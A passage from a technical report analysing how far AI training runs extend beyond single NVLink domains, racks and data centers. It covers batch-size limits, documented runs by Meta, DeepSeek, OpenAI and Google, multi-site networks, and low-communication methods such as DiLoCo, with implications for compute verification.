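So each rack needs about 6,000 tokens per step to stay busy while it exchanges gradients. A batch of 16 million tokens could keep about 2,700 racks busy, or almost 200,000 GPUs. If the switches didn't sum the gradients, it could still keep about 1,400 racks busy. The newer Vera Rubin racks need only about 2,300 tokens each, because the speed of their outside network has grown more than their computing speed. The hall with 100 of them could train one model with less than 2% of such a batch.

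These figures are optimistic because they assume the whole exchange overlaps with the computation. The final gradients are ready only toward the end of a step, so in practice some of the exchange happens after the computation. In the worst case, with no overlap, a rack with 5,800 tokens would spend half its time waiting. It would need ten times as many tokens to cut the waiting to about 9% of the step, and the batch would then be enough for about 270 racks, which is still about 20,000 GPUs.

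The number of chips in a domain also cancels out, as long as every chip has its own network adapter. An eight-GPU server with the same chips and adapters has a ninth of the rack's speed and outside bandwidth, so it also needs about 5,800 tokens. The same batch would be enough for 2,700 of these servers, but they would contain only 22,000 GPUs. Larger domains thus increase the maximum size of a run. An operator with small domains can also increase it by using pipeline parallelism to spread each copy of the model over several domains. The condition strictly applies to the group of chips that holds one copy, and Meta's groups spanned 16 servers.

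Developers can't get past the ceiling by making the batch larger. A gradient is an estimate from a sample of text, and beyond some point a bigger sample hardly improves it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation in which the progress from one step is proportional to 1/(1 + *B*₀/*B*), where *B* is the batch size and *B*₀ is a constant called the critical batch size. A batch of *B*₀ tokens achieves half the greatest possible progress. Doubling it achieves two thirds, so twice the computation yields only a third more progress. The critical batch size grows during training as the model improves, but researchers disagree about how fast it grows with the size of a run.

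Mixture-of-experts models need many more tokens. All their parameters have gradients to exchange, but only the active ones contribute to the computation for a token. The result therefore has to be multiplied by total over active parameters:

*T* ≥ *bFu*/(6*W*) × (total parameters / active parameters)

For DeepSeek-V3 the multiplier is 685/37, or about 18.5, which raises the requirement from 5,800 tokens per copy to about 108,000. A batch of 16 million tokens is then enough for only about 150 copies. NVIDIA's test with this model used a batch of 34 million tokens, enough for about 310. With one rack per copy, 310 copies would use 22,000 GPUs, fewer than many companies now have in one place. With each copy spread over 256 GPUs, as in NVIDIA's test, they would use almost 80,000. For sparse models, then, the edge of the domain somewhat affects how developers arrange a large run, though they have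 ways to continue past it.

If the whole GB200 rack shared a single connection of 1 gigabit per second, its outside bandwidth would fall from 3.6 TB/s to 0.125 GB/s, a factor of 28,800, and the required number of tokens would rise to about 170 million per step. This is ten times the entire batch, so the rack would spend most of its time waiting even if it processed the whole batch alone. Sending the gradients once for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take 1.8 hours. With about a million steps in the run, the exchanges alone would take roughly 190 years, unless the developer used a low-communication method that exchanges updates less often. Text is far smaller than gradients, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting outside links to a speed that suits only text.

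The condition therefore depends much more on the speed of the outside network than on whether there is an edge. The edge of a rack barely affects training a dense model when each GPU has 400 gigabits per second to the outside, but a rack with only 1 gigabit per second in total is almost isolated from any conventional run.

### Checking the condition against Llama

Llama's gradients are 405 billion × 2 bytes, or about 810 GB. Each group of 128 GPUs has to exchange this amount every 6.2 seconds, which is 131 GB/s each way. The group's adapters can carry 128 × 50 GB/s, or 6,400 GB/s, so the gradients use about 2% of its network capacity. The condition also gives about 2%, since each copy needed about 2,700 tokens per step and received 131,000.

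The real traffic was heavier because Meta added up the gradients as 32-bit numbers, which doubles their size, and the GPUs also had to collect the updated parameters. If the parameters were sent as 16-bit numbers, the total was 6 bytes per parameter and about 390 GB/s per group, or 6% of capacity. Even if none of this communication overlapped with computation, it would have added only about 0.4 seconds to a step.

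Meta's network connected GPUs in sections of 3,072, with only a seventh of the full bandwidth between sections. If all 390 GB/s had crossed between sections, it would have used 43% of a group's share of that bandwidth. Meta arranged its jobs to keep traffic between sections low.

The measured speeds confirm that the exchange slowed training only slightly. When Meta went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384 with the same batch size, utilization fell from 43% to 41%. Meta attributes the drop to each copy of the model processing fewer tokens. The larger configuration used 2,048 NVLink domains to train one model, so an inspector who treated each domain as the limit of a training run would have underestimated the run by a factor of 2,048.

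### What the size of a domain does limit

Domain size matters most for how finely engineers can split a model without slowing training. To train DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA distributes the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs. With H100s, the 64 GPUs span eight servers, and NVIDIA reports that with standard software, traffic between the servers would take up nearly half of each training step. In a GB200 rack, all 64 GPUs fit inside one domain, and the main bottleneck becomes the CPUs that send work to the GPUs.

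A larger domain also helps when there are too many chips for the batch. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) considers a 480-billion-parameter model with a batch of 16 million tokens. On 8,000 GPUs, domain size hardly matters. On 32,000 GPUs, utilization is 87% with 32-GPU domains and 68% with eight-GPU domains. These figures are probably simulated, as hardly anyone had 32,000 GPUs in domains of 32 at the time, but such a gap is to be expected because the batch contains only about 2,000 sequences of 8,000 tokens. If tensor parallelism can't extend beyond eight GPUs, the cluster consists of about 4,000 groups, twice as many as there are sequences. The groups then have to share sequences through longer pipelines or by splitting them, which adds idle time or traffic. With groups of 32, each group can have two whole sequences.

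Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, has argued that domain size matters more for running models than for the first, largest stage of training. He calls a domain a "scale-up world" and the number of chips in it the "world size". A model generates text one token at a time, and each token takes little computation, so an operator has to serve many requests at once to use the chips well. The chips must hold the model in fast memory, along with a record of each request's earlier tokens, known as the KV cache. The domain's memory therefore limits how many requests it can serve at once, and serving fewer makes each token cost more. A large domain also allows more tensor parallelism, which is one of the few ways to generate a single long answer faster.

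Llama's cache takes up about 0.5 MB per token, or 52 GB for a request with 100,000 tokens. The model takes up 405 GB when stored at 8 bits per parameter. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, enough for the model and four such requests. A GB200 rack has 13.8 TB, enough for the model and about 260 requests.

Much of that difference comes from the newer chips, which have 192 GB of memory each instead of 80. Eight GB200 chips on their own would have room for 21 requests, so the rack holds only a little over a third more per chip. The advantage grows with the size of the model: with 1.2 trillion parameters and the same cache per token, eight GB200 chips would have room for six requests and the rack for more than 240, or four to five times as many per chip.

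This matters for training because of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Generating the attempts is the same work as serving users, and the attempts can be very long. NVIDIA mentions maximum lengths of 128,000 or even a million tokens. Nesov argues that small domains made large models slow and expensive to run and to improve this way, so developers had less reason to train them at all. He expects going far beyond 72 chips to help less than going from eight to 72 did, because an NVL72 rack is already roughly big enough for the model sizes that make the best use of training systems that cost about $30 billion.

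Newer measurements suggest that moving from eight to 72 GPUs per domain mattered less for the main stage of training than the headline speeds imply. NVIDIA trained DeepSeek-V3 at 368 × 10¹² operations per second per GPU on H100s and 1,048 × 10¹² on GB200s. The GB200s were 2.8 times as fast, but their peak 8-bit speed is 2.5 times as high, so the H100s reached 19% of their peak and the GB200s 21%. NVIDIA also trained Qwen3-235B, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, on 256 GPUs of each type using 16-bit numbers. The H100s reached 32% of their peak and the GB200s 30%.

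These tests understate the benefit of large domains because the H100 runs needed more elaborate software to hide the traffic between servers, and a less expert team might not have come close to 19%. The tests also provide little evidence about exchanging gradients between racks. In the GB200 test of DeepSeek-V3, 64-way expert parallelism and four pipeline stages used all 256 GPUs, so there was no second copy of the experts to average gradients with.

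Tao and colleagues trained far larger models on eight-GPU domains. Their software ran a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 B300 GPUs at 858 × 10¹² useful operations per second per GPU. NVIDIA reached 1,233 × 10¹² with DeepSeek-V3 on 72-GPU racks of the same generation. The gap of about 30% is hard to attribute to domain size, because Tao and colleagues used a model almost twice as large and saved memory by discarding and recalculating intermediate results in every layer. In a separate test, this recalculation alone reduced speed by about a fifth.

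Software can make as much difference as the domain. Sul and colleagues, who work partly at the coding-assistant company Cursor, rewrote the part of its training software that handles experts. This raised speed by 41% on 512 GPUs in several GB300 racks, with no change in hardware. They also found that in almost half of their test cases, existing systems designed for ordinary networks ran slower inside a rack than a simple baseline. Early comparisons of 8-GPU and 72-GPU domains may therefore have understated the advantage of the larger ones.

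Small domains can also handle training on long texts. For the last part of Llama's training, Meta used sequences of 131,072 tokens and split each one across 16 groups of eight GPUs. Utilization fell only from 41% to 38%. None of these measurements covers generating long answers, so they don't address the core of Nesov's argument. They do show that a developer with eight-GPU domains can train very large models, with a moderate loss of speed and a larger engineering burden.

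### Data-movement and latency limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a run could become before moving data slowed it badly. They simulated clusters of increasing size and searched for the fastest combination of all the forms of parallelism, allowing three months for each run. They counted a run as inefficient when utilization fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain.

With H100s in eight-GPU domains, dense training crosses that line at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 40 times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run. If NVLink could join any number of GPUs, the line would move to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, extending efficient training only twentyfold. If the largest runs grow by a factor of 4.2 each year, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, they would grow 40-fold in about two and a half years.

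Beyond these limits, an operator could still add chips and accept lower utilization, but latency, the minimum time an operation takes however little data it involves, eventually limits the size of a run. A token has to pass through the layers in order, and each training step has to wait for the previous one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 layers, each with two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and at least 9 microseconds per multiplication, including communication. A step then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so about 2 billion steps fit into three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that makes 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. With the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run in that time is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, however many chips are used.

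All these limits are uncertain because they vary with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. In the baseline, the critical batch size grows slowly with the size of the run. If it grows as fast as DeepSeek researchers have reported, the efficient limit for H100s rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic. Cost might limit runs first, since they estimate that a 10³⁰ FLOP run would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

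## Do real training runs stop at the edge of a domain or of a building?

All the well-documented large training runs have used several domains, and one of the newest used about a thousand. Most stayed within one building or one cluster, but Google has trained Gemini models across several data centers since 2023.

The table orders the main runs by the widest boundary they crossed. All of them used conventional synchronized training, in which all chips work on the same step and start the next only when the slowest has finished.

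| Run | Chips | Domains | Network between domains | Efficiency | Widest boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | 256 | InfiniBand | About 17% of 8-bit peak | Edge of a server |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100 | 2,048 | Ethernet, 400 Gb/s per chip | 41% of 16-bit peak | Edge of a server |
| OpenAI pretraining run | 50,000 GB200 | About 700 | Ethernet, 800 Gb/s per chip | – | Edge of a rack |
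| Pretraining run on the same type of network | 75,000, probably GB200 | About 1,040 | Ethernet, 800 Gb/s per chip | – | Edge of a rack |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 2 | Google's data-center network | 46% of 16-bit peak | Edge of a pod |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (2023) | A "large fleet" of TPU v4 | – | Google's networks | – | Wall of a data center |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | 18,000 to 180,000 TPU v5p (estimate) | 2 to 20 (estimate) | Google's networks | – | Wall of a data center |

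### Small domains in one building

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on a cluster of about 24,000 H100s in one data center building, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Each rack held two servers, and each server was a separate NVLink domain. The run required 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take about 67 days at the measured speed of 16,384 GPUs.

Batch size was a tighter limit than the building or its power supply, neither of which explains why the run stopped at 16,384 GPUs. A third of the cluster was not part of it, and at 700 watts each, the chips in the run drew only about 11 megawatts. If Meta had doubled the number of copies of the model again, each copy would have had eight sequences per step instead of 16, and by Meta's formula, the ratio of idle time to working time in the pipeline would have doubled.

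DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The chips were in 256 eight-GPU servers connected by InfiniBand. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens and about 2.66 million GPU-hours. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, that is roughly 340 × 10¹² operations per second per GPU, or 17% of the chip's 8-bit peak and 35% of its 16-bit peak. The 8-bit peak is the fairer comparison because DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic at 8 bits. NVIDIA later measured a similar 19% for the same model on H100s.

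### A thousand racks

The best-documented runs on GB200 chips are far larger. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), which describes the network in OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters, reports a production run by OpenAI on 50,000 GB200s and another pretraining run on 75,000 GPUs. The 800-gigabit adapters in the second run suggest that its GPUs were GB200s too. If every rack holds 72 chips, the two runs used about 700 and 1,040 domains. If utilization were 35%, 75,000 GB200s would perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is about the estimated total for Grok 4.

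Bandwidth drops at the edge of the rack, but beyond it the network is almost uniform. In a test on a similar cluster, a GPU could send about 770 gigabits per second to another GPU, whether they shared a first-layer switch or were connected through the second layer. Going through the second layer raised the delay only from 5.1 to 6.5 microseconds. On such a cluster, there is little reason to place a run on one group of racks rather than another.

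The next boundary comes from the number of ports on a switch. A current switch handles 51.2 terabits per second, or 64 ports at 800 gigabits each, and three layers of these switches can connect 65,536 GPUs at full bandwidth. Araujo and colleagues divide each GPU's connection into as many as eight links of 100 gigabits and give each link its own parallel network. The same switch then has 512 ports. A first-layer switch uses 256 of them for GPUs, and a second-layer switch can reach 512 first-layer switches, so two layers connect 256 × 512 = 131,072 GPUs. This design needs two thirds of the optical parts and three fifths of the switches of a three-layer network. An operator can connect more GPUs by adding a layer or accepting less bandwidth between parts of the cluster, so this boundary is a matter of cost.

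Synchronization makes the whole run as slow as its slowest part. During the 50,000-GPU run, a faulty optical transceiver made the links of three of the roughly 12,500 servers drop in and out for about a minute. The whole run slowed by about 25% until the links recovered. Araujo and colleagues designed their network mainly to survive such faults, which become more common as a run grows.

Large runs also lose utilization to restarts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilization of 21% for steady pretraining on B300 GPUs, but 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included. That drop of three percentage points is larger than the two-point drop Meta saw when it doubled the number of domains.

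Both runs may well have stayed within one site. OpenAI says that Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater data centers use this network. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes each Fairwater data center as a single cluster, in a two-story building that keeps the cables short. The 50,000-GPU run was in one cluster. But Araujo and colleagues also use an extension of their routing method to send traffic between clusters, so the network can extend beyond one cluster.

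### Several TPU pods

In 2022, Google trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, on two TPU v4 pods, using 3,072 chips in each and connecting the pods through its data-center network. Google measured about 1.95 times the speed of a single pod. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which uses the run to test a simulator, gives a utilization of 46.2%.

In 2023, Google ran a wider test on 50,944 TPU v5e chips in 199 pods of 256. It measured training speed and did not produce a finished model, so it is weaker evidence than PaLM that such a run can last for months. But it shows that synchronized training software could already handle about 200 domains, each small by Google's standards.

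### Google's runs across data centers

Gemini 1.0 Ultra is the first large model known to have been trained across data centers. Google's technical report, *Gemini*, describes a large fleet of TPU v4 chips "across multiple data centers". Optical switches could rearrange the domains in about ten seconds, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Training Gemini*, and Google kept a few blocks of 64 chips in each pod as spares.

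*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google trained these models with synchronized data parallelism across multiple pods, each with 8,960 TPU v5p chips, in multiple data centers. The pods therefore mainly exchanged gradients.

According to the report, chips spent 93.4% of the run on computation. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but the system could drop the affected group of chips and continue at about 97% of its speed after tens of seconds. With the earlier software, each interruption had delayed training by ten minutes or more. Google lost the other 6.6% of the time in roughly equal parts to these reconfigurations and to rarer faults that they could not handle.

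The 93.4% is the share of time spent computing steps, even when chips ran well below their peak speed, so it doesn't measure utilization. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks, so new steps took up about 89% of the time. The figures don't separate the effect of crossing between data centers from that of running so many chips, but Google attributes the lost time to faults rather than distance.

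Google does not give the number of pods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) estimates 2 to 20 pods, based on a guess that training the final model took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days. The estimate uses the chip's 8-bit speed. If Google trained at 16 bits with the same utilization, it would have needed twice as many pods.

The distance between the data centers is also uncertain. Epoch AI suspects that the pods were in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. But it also writes, in an analysis of power demands, that Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, neither the number of sites nor the distance between them is clear for Gemini 1.0.

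Google has suitable sites close together. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes three around Council Bluffs and Omaha that are about 15 miles apart, and another about 50 miles away. A signal would take roughly 0.1 milliseconds to travel the shorter distance and 0.4 milliseconds to travel the longer one, both negligible compared with a training step that lasts seconds.

### Networks built for joint training

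By late 2026, several operators had built scale-across networks for joint training, but few had reported a particular run that used one.

| Network | Sites | Published capacity | Reported training use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Virgo and Jupiter | Several data centers | 134,000 TPU 8t chips in one data center, over a million across sites | Gemini crossed data centers on older chips; no run named for the TPU 8t |
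| Microsoft's AI WAN | Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,000 km apart | 120,000 miles of fiber | No run named |
| Meta's Prometheus network | Several buildings in one region, with links to other regions | 16 to 48 Pb/s per pair of regions | Large training jobs, none named |
| WhiteFiber Continuum | Two sites 83 km apart | 136 Tb/s | No run named |

Google's figures describe how many chips it can connect. The 134,000 chips would fill 14 pods, and a million chips would need about eight networks of that size. Siman-Tov and Singh write that Jupiter, the storage network, also links Google's sites.

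Microsoft's network connects the Fairwater site near Atlanta, which opened in October 2025, to the one in Wisconsin. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, one manager says the sites support a single job. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud division, describes training across regions as a need that "nobody's really run into" yet. That is hard to reconcile with Gemini 2.5 unless he means distant regions rather than just separate data centers. Microsoft also wants to use the network to move different kinds of work to whichever site has free chips, so a cable between two clusters doesn't prove that they have trained a model together.

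Microsoft's spending on fiber suggests that it takes training across data centers seriously. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. Patel infers that Microsoft and OpenAI have worked out how to train across several of them. The deals are consistent with that, but they are evidence of a plan rather than a completed run.

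Meta had to spread a cluster across several buildings earlier, when it connected 129,000 H100s. According to Converge Digest, the company emptied five neighboring data centers to get enough power and cooling, dug new trenches for fiber, and designed robots to move the racks. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 90 megawatts, eight times as much as those in the Llama run.

Prometheus, Meta's next large cluster, is already running in New Albany, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. Meta plans to extend later clusters over regions hundreds of kilometers apart. Meta says the links from each building's network to the layer that joins the buildings typically have an oversubscription ratio of about 4.5:1. In *OCP Summit 2026*, Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) discuss how large training jobs deal with failures on this multi-site network. They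 also say that Meta's new networking supports its Muse models, but they do not say that any particular model was trained across several sites.

WhiteFiber's network is much smaller, but its published figures show how little bandwidth gradients need. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) reports a capacity of 136 terabits per second between sites and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. That capacity equals only 340 GPU adapters at 400 gigabits per second, so a run that needed full bandwidth between sites would gain little from a second site. But with data parallelism, each site can sum its own gradients and send only the total. Llama's 810 GB of gradients would cross the link in about 50 milliseconds, less than 1% of a 6.2-second step. The traffic between sites would stay the same if each site had ten times as many racks.

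Two recent engineering papers are more pessimistic about long distances. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) calls ordinary synchronized training over a wide-area network infeasible because the workers would be idle for too long. It proposes special network hardware that copies and adds up the updates on the way. *ScaleAcross* (2026) warns that exchanging gradients is sensitive to variations in delay and needs steady, high bandwidth.

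Both concerns are valid for a slow or shared connection, but wide-area networks vary enormously in speed. Epoch AI calculates that in one second, a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the gradients of a model with only 560 million parameters. Meta's links between regions are at least 1.6 million times as fast. Epoch AI also reports that, in a test, NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

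### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI used this arithmetic to study whether a developer that could not get 10 gigawatts in one place could spread a training run far larger than any so far across many smaller sites. Its design places data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

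Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 GB200 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30% utilization and 8-bit precision, they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 100 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Epoch AI assumes a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens.

The time for each step depends on the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolates from smaller experiments to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. It allows 5% of each step, or about 240 milliseconds, for the exchange between sites.

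In a ring that sends data both ways, each link has to carry about one full set of gradients in each direction:

72 × 10¹² parameters × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits

At 6 petabits per second, this takes 190 milliseconds. The signal takes another 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring, and switches add less than one millisecond. The total is about 220 milliseconds, so the run would take at most five days longer than on a single site. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that no communication overlaps with computation.

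Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Meta's reported links between regions are already three to eight times as fast. The racks could also send data fast enough. The smallest site would have about 1,530 racks, whose adapters can send a total of 44 petabits per second, and its two links in the ring would need 12 petabits per second.

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for the fiber and its installation, at about $60,000 per kilometer, and $120 million for switches. This is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

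The estimate seems to omit one large item, the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light. A 6-petabit link made of 800-gigabit channels needs 7,500 transceivers at each end, or about 345,000 for the whole ring. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion. The network would then cost more than nine times as much, but still under 2% of the cost of the data centers and racks.

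The batch size is a more fragile assumption. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million tokens per step. If the 10-gigawatt run could not usefully exceed that batch size, it would need 17 times as many steps, each lasting 0.27 seconds. Five percent of a step would be 14 milliseconds, less time than light takes to travel around the ring. Extra bandwidth could not then meet the target, so the developer would have to overlap the exchange with computation, accept a slower run or choose sites closer together.

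### Power, cost and physics

Physical limits did not determine how far any run in the table extended. Fiber between Wisconsin and Atlanta would add roughly 10 milliseconds to a round trip, or 0.2% of a training step as long as Llama's. Copper's short reach does limit the size of a rack's domain, but every run in the table used more than one domain.

Network cost affects a cluster's layout more than its total size. It explains why Meta gave the sections of its Llama cluster only a seventh of full bandwidth between them, and why Araujo and colleagues worked hard to avoid a third layer of switches. Neither choice prevented a run from using several sections or more than a thousand racks.

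Operators most often give power as their reason for going beyond one building. Meta used five data centers because of power limits, and Microsoft cites land and power for putting its second Fairwater site so far from the first. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, describes the same pressure across the industry. Power is a less certain explanation for Gemini 2.5, because Epoch AI puts its power demand at 20 to 200 megawatts, most likely around 40, which a single large site could supply. Google may have used pods where it already had them.

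Developers still have good reasons to stay on one site. Long links can fail, software for several sites is more complex, and fiber across state lines needs many permits. A single site also leaves a developer free to adopt future training methods that need more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to spread a run over several sites mainly at scales above 10 gigawatts. Between those scales, the choice will probably depend on which utility can deliver power soonest, since requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process.

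The amount of power in one place varies so much that building boundaries are a poor guide to the size of a training run. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Atlanta has 636 megawatts for its computing equipment and the capacity of 769,000 H100s. A run on 75,000 GB200s would need about a quarter of that power. Meta's cluster of 129,000 H100s had a sixth of Fairwater Atlanta's computing capacity but occupied five buildings.

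## Can slow links combine capacity too?

Slow links can combine groups of chips into one training run if the groups exchange updates rarely enough. The runs in the previous section synchronized at every step, which requires fast fiber when the chips are in different buildings. Low-communication training lets each group work alone for many steps and can cut traffic by a factor of hundreds. In tests with a few groups, the models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. But quality falls as the number of groups grows. The largest model trained over the ordinary internet by early 2026 took about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4.

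### Inner steps and outer updates

Most current methods build on the one that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. Each group of chips starts from the same model and trains its own copy on its own share of the data for *H* steps. These inner steps are ordinary training, and nothing has to cross between the groups. Each group then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. If θ is the shared starting model, θₘ is group *m*'s copy and there are *M* groups, the average difference is:

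Δ = (1/*M*) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

The outer update treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to correct the shared model. Every group then continues from the corrected model. Simply subtracting Δ would make the new model the average of the copies. Douillard and colleagues got better results with momentum, which adds part of the earlier updates to the new one.

Each exchange is as large as a conventional gradient exchange but happens only once every *H* steps, so the traffic falls by a factor of *H*. In the main experiment, eight groups trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same data and computation. A conventional run that spread the same computation over eight times as many steps reached 14.72,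 but it took eight times as long.

### Smaller and smoother exchanges

DiLoCo's exchanges are rare, but all the parameters move at once while the chips wait, so a slow link still delays training. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated this for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. For chips to spend half their time computing, exchanging every 100 steps reduces the required bandwidth from 126.5 to 2 gigabits per second, a factor of 63. For them to spend 95% of their time computing, the requirement falls only from 324 to 34 gigabits per second, a factor of less than ten.

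*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduced the waiting by sending the model in pieces. In a 24-layer model, each piece contains three layers, so the peak load on the link is an eighth of what it was. The groups also keep training while a piece is in transit and merge the averaged version into their copies when it arrives. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by less than 0.2%. The groups also reduce the amount of data by sending each number in 4 bits.

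With these changes and 100 steps between exchanges, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens reached the same loss as a conventionally trained one. It exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418, about 400 times less. The rarer exchanges account for a factor of 100, and the remaining factor of 4 is what one would expect from replacing 16-bit numbers with 4-bit ones. Douillard and colleagues estimate that over a link of 1 gigabit per second, the run would take 8.75 hours instead of 1,097. With unlimited bandwidth, either method would take 6.75 hours.

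The same reduction would cut a group's gradient traffic in the Llama run from 131 GB/s to about 0.33 GB/s, or 2.6 gigabits per second. This assumes the method works for a model 400 times larger than the one tested.

The components also depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to use the overlap alone, without sending the model in pieces. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another.

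Groups can compress their updates further by sending only the largest changes. SparseLoCo, a method used in the Covenant-72B run described below, divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends 64 values from each. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 4,096 × 32 bits to 64 × 14 bits, a factor of 146. Each group stores what it didn't send and adds most of it to its next update, a technique called error feedback.

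Error feedback probably makes such coarse numbers usable. When researchers at Google compressed updates without it, the loss rose by only 0.09% with 4-bit numbers but by 32% with 2-bit numbers.

### Groups that don't wait for each other

In both DiLoCo and its streaming version, one broken or slow group can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removes this dependence with a central program that runs on ordinary CPUs. The program collects a piece of the model from whichever groups are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time, and sends back an updated version. Groups that have processed more data get more weight. A group that fails can rejoin later by copying the current state from a healthy one.

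The team tested this with simulated failures. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year, one fails every 26 seconds on average. With eight groups, the system would use 88% of its capacity for productive training, compared with 58% for a conventional run that can drop failed parts and continue. The team then trained a real model with 5 billion parameters while removing capacity in the same pattern as in the simulation, and its average test scores hardly changed.

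Groups can also use different chips. The team combined two types of TPU whose speeds differed by up to 18%, and added another 10% of artificial variation. The system was productive 84% of the time when every group had to wait for the slowest, and all the time when they didn't. The model was about as good either way.

In one test, eight groups in four regions of the United States trained a model with 12 billion parameters about as fast as eight groups in a single data center. Conventional training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because the operator of a large conventional run would reserve extra bandwidth, and the team had not.

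Groups can join and leave during a run, which may be the most awkward result for an inspector, because a list of the chips in use could be out of date within a day. One experiment started with four groups and at times used up to 16, to imitate daily swings in spare capacity. The run finished in 62% of the usual time, with no clear loss of quality.

| Method | Steps between exchanges | Reduction in data sent | Parameters in the test |
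|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 500 | 500 times | 150 million |
| Streaming DiLoCo | 100 | 400 times | 1 billion |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 24 | 24 times | Up to 12 billion |
| SparseLoCo in Covenant-72B | 30 | About 4,400 times | 72 billion |

The last figure is the reduction in a group's uploads relative to sending 32-bit gradients at every step. It would be half as large relative to 16-bit gradients. Decoupled DiLoCo also reduces the bandwidth needed by more than its factor of 24, because its exchanges overlap with computation. In a simulation with eight data centers, a 5-billion-parameter model and one-second steps, it needed 3 gigabits per second to keep chips computing 90% of the time, while conventional training needed 183. Sending 4-bit numbers lowered Decoupled DiLoCo's requirement to 0.75 gigabits per second.

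### How much quality is lost

Charles and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on quality. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, both conventionally and with DiLoCo, and tuned the settings separately for each combination. With DiLoCo, the groups exchanged updates every 30 steps. They used the results to predict good settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, then trained those too. The table gives the difference in loss from conventional training, so a positive number means a worse model.

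| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

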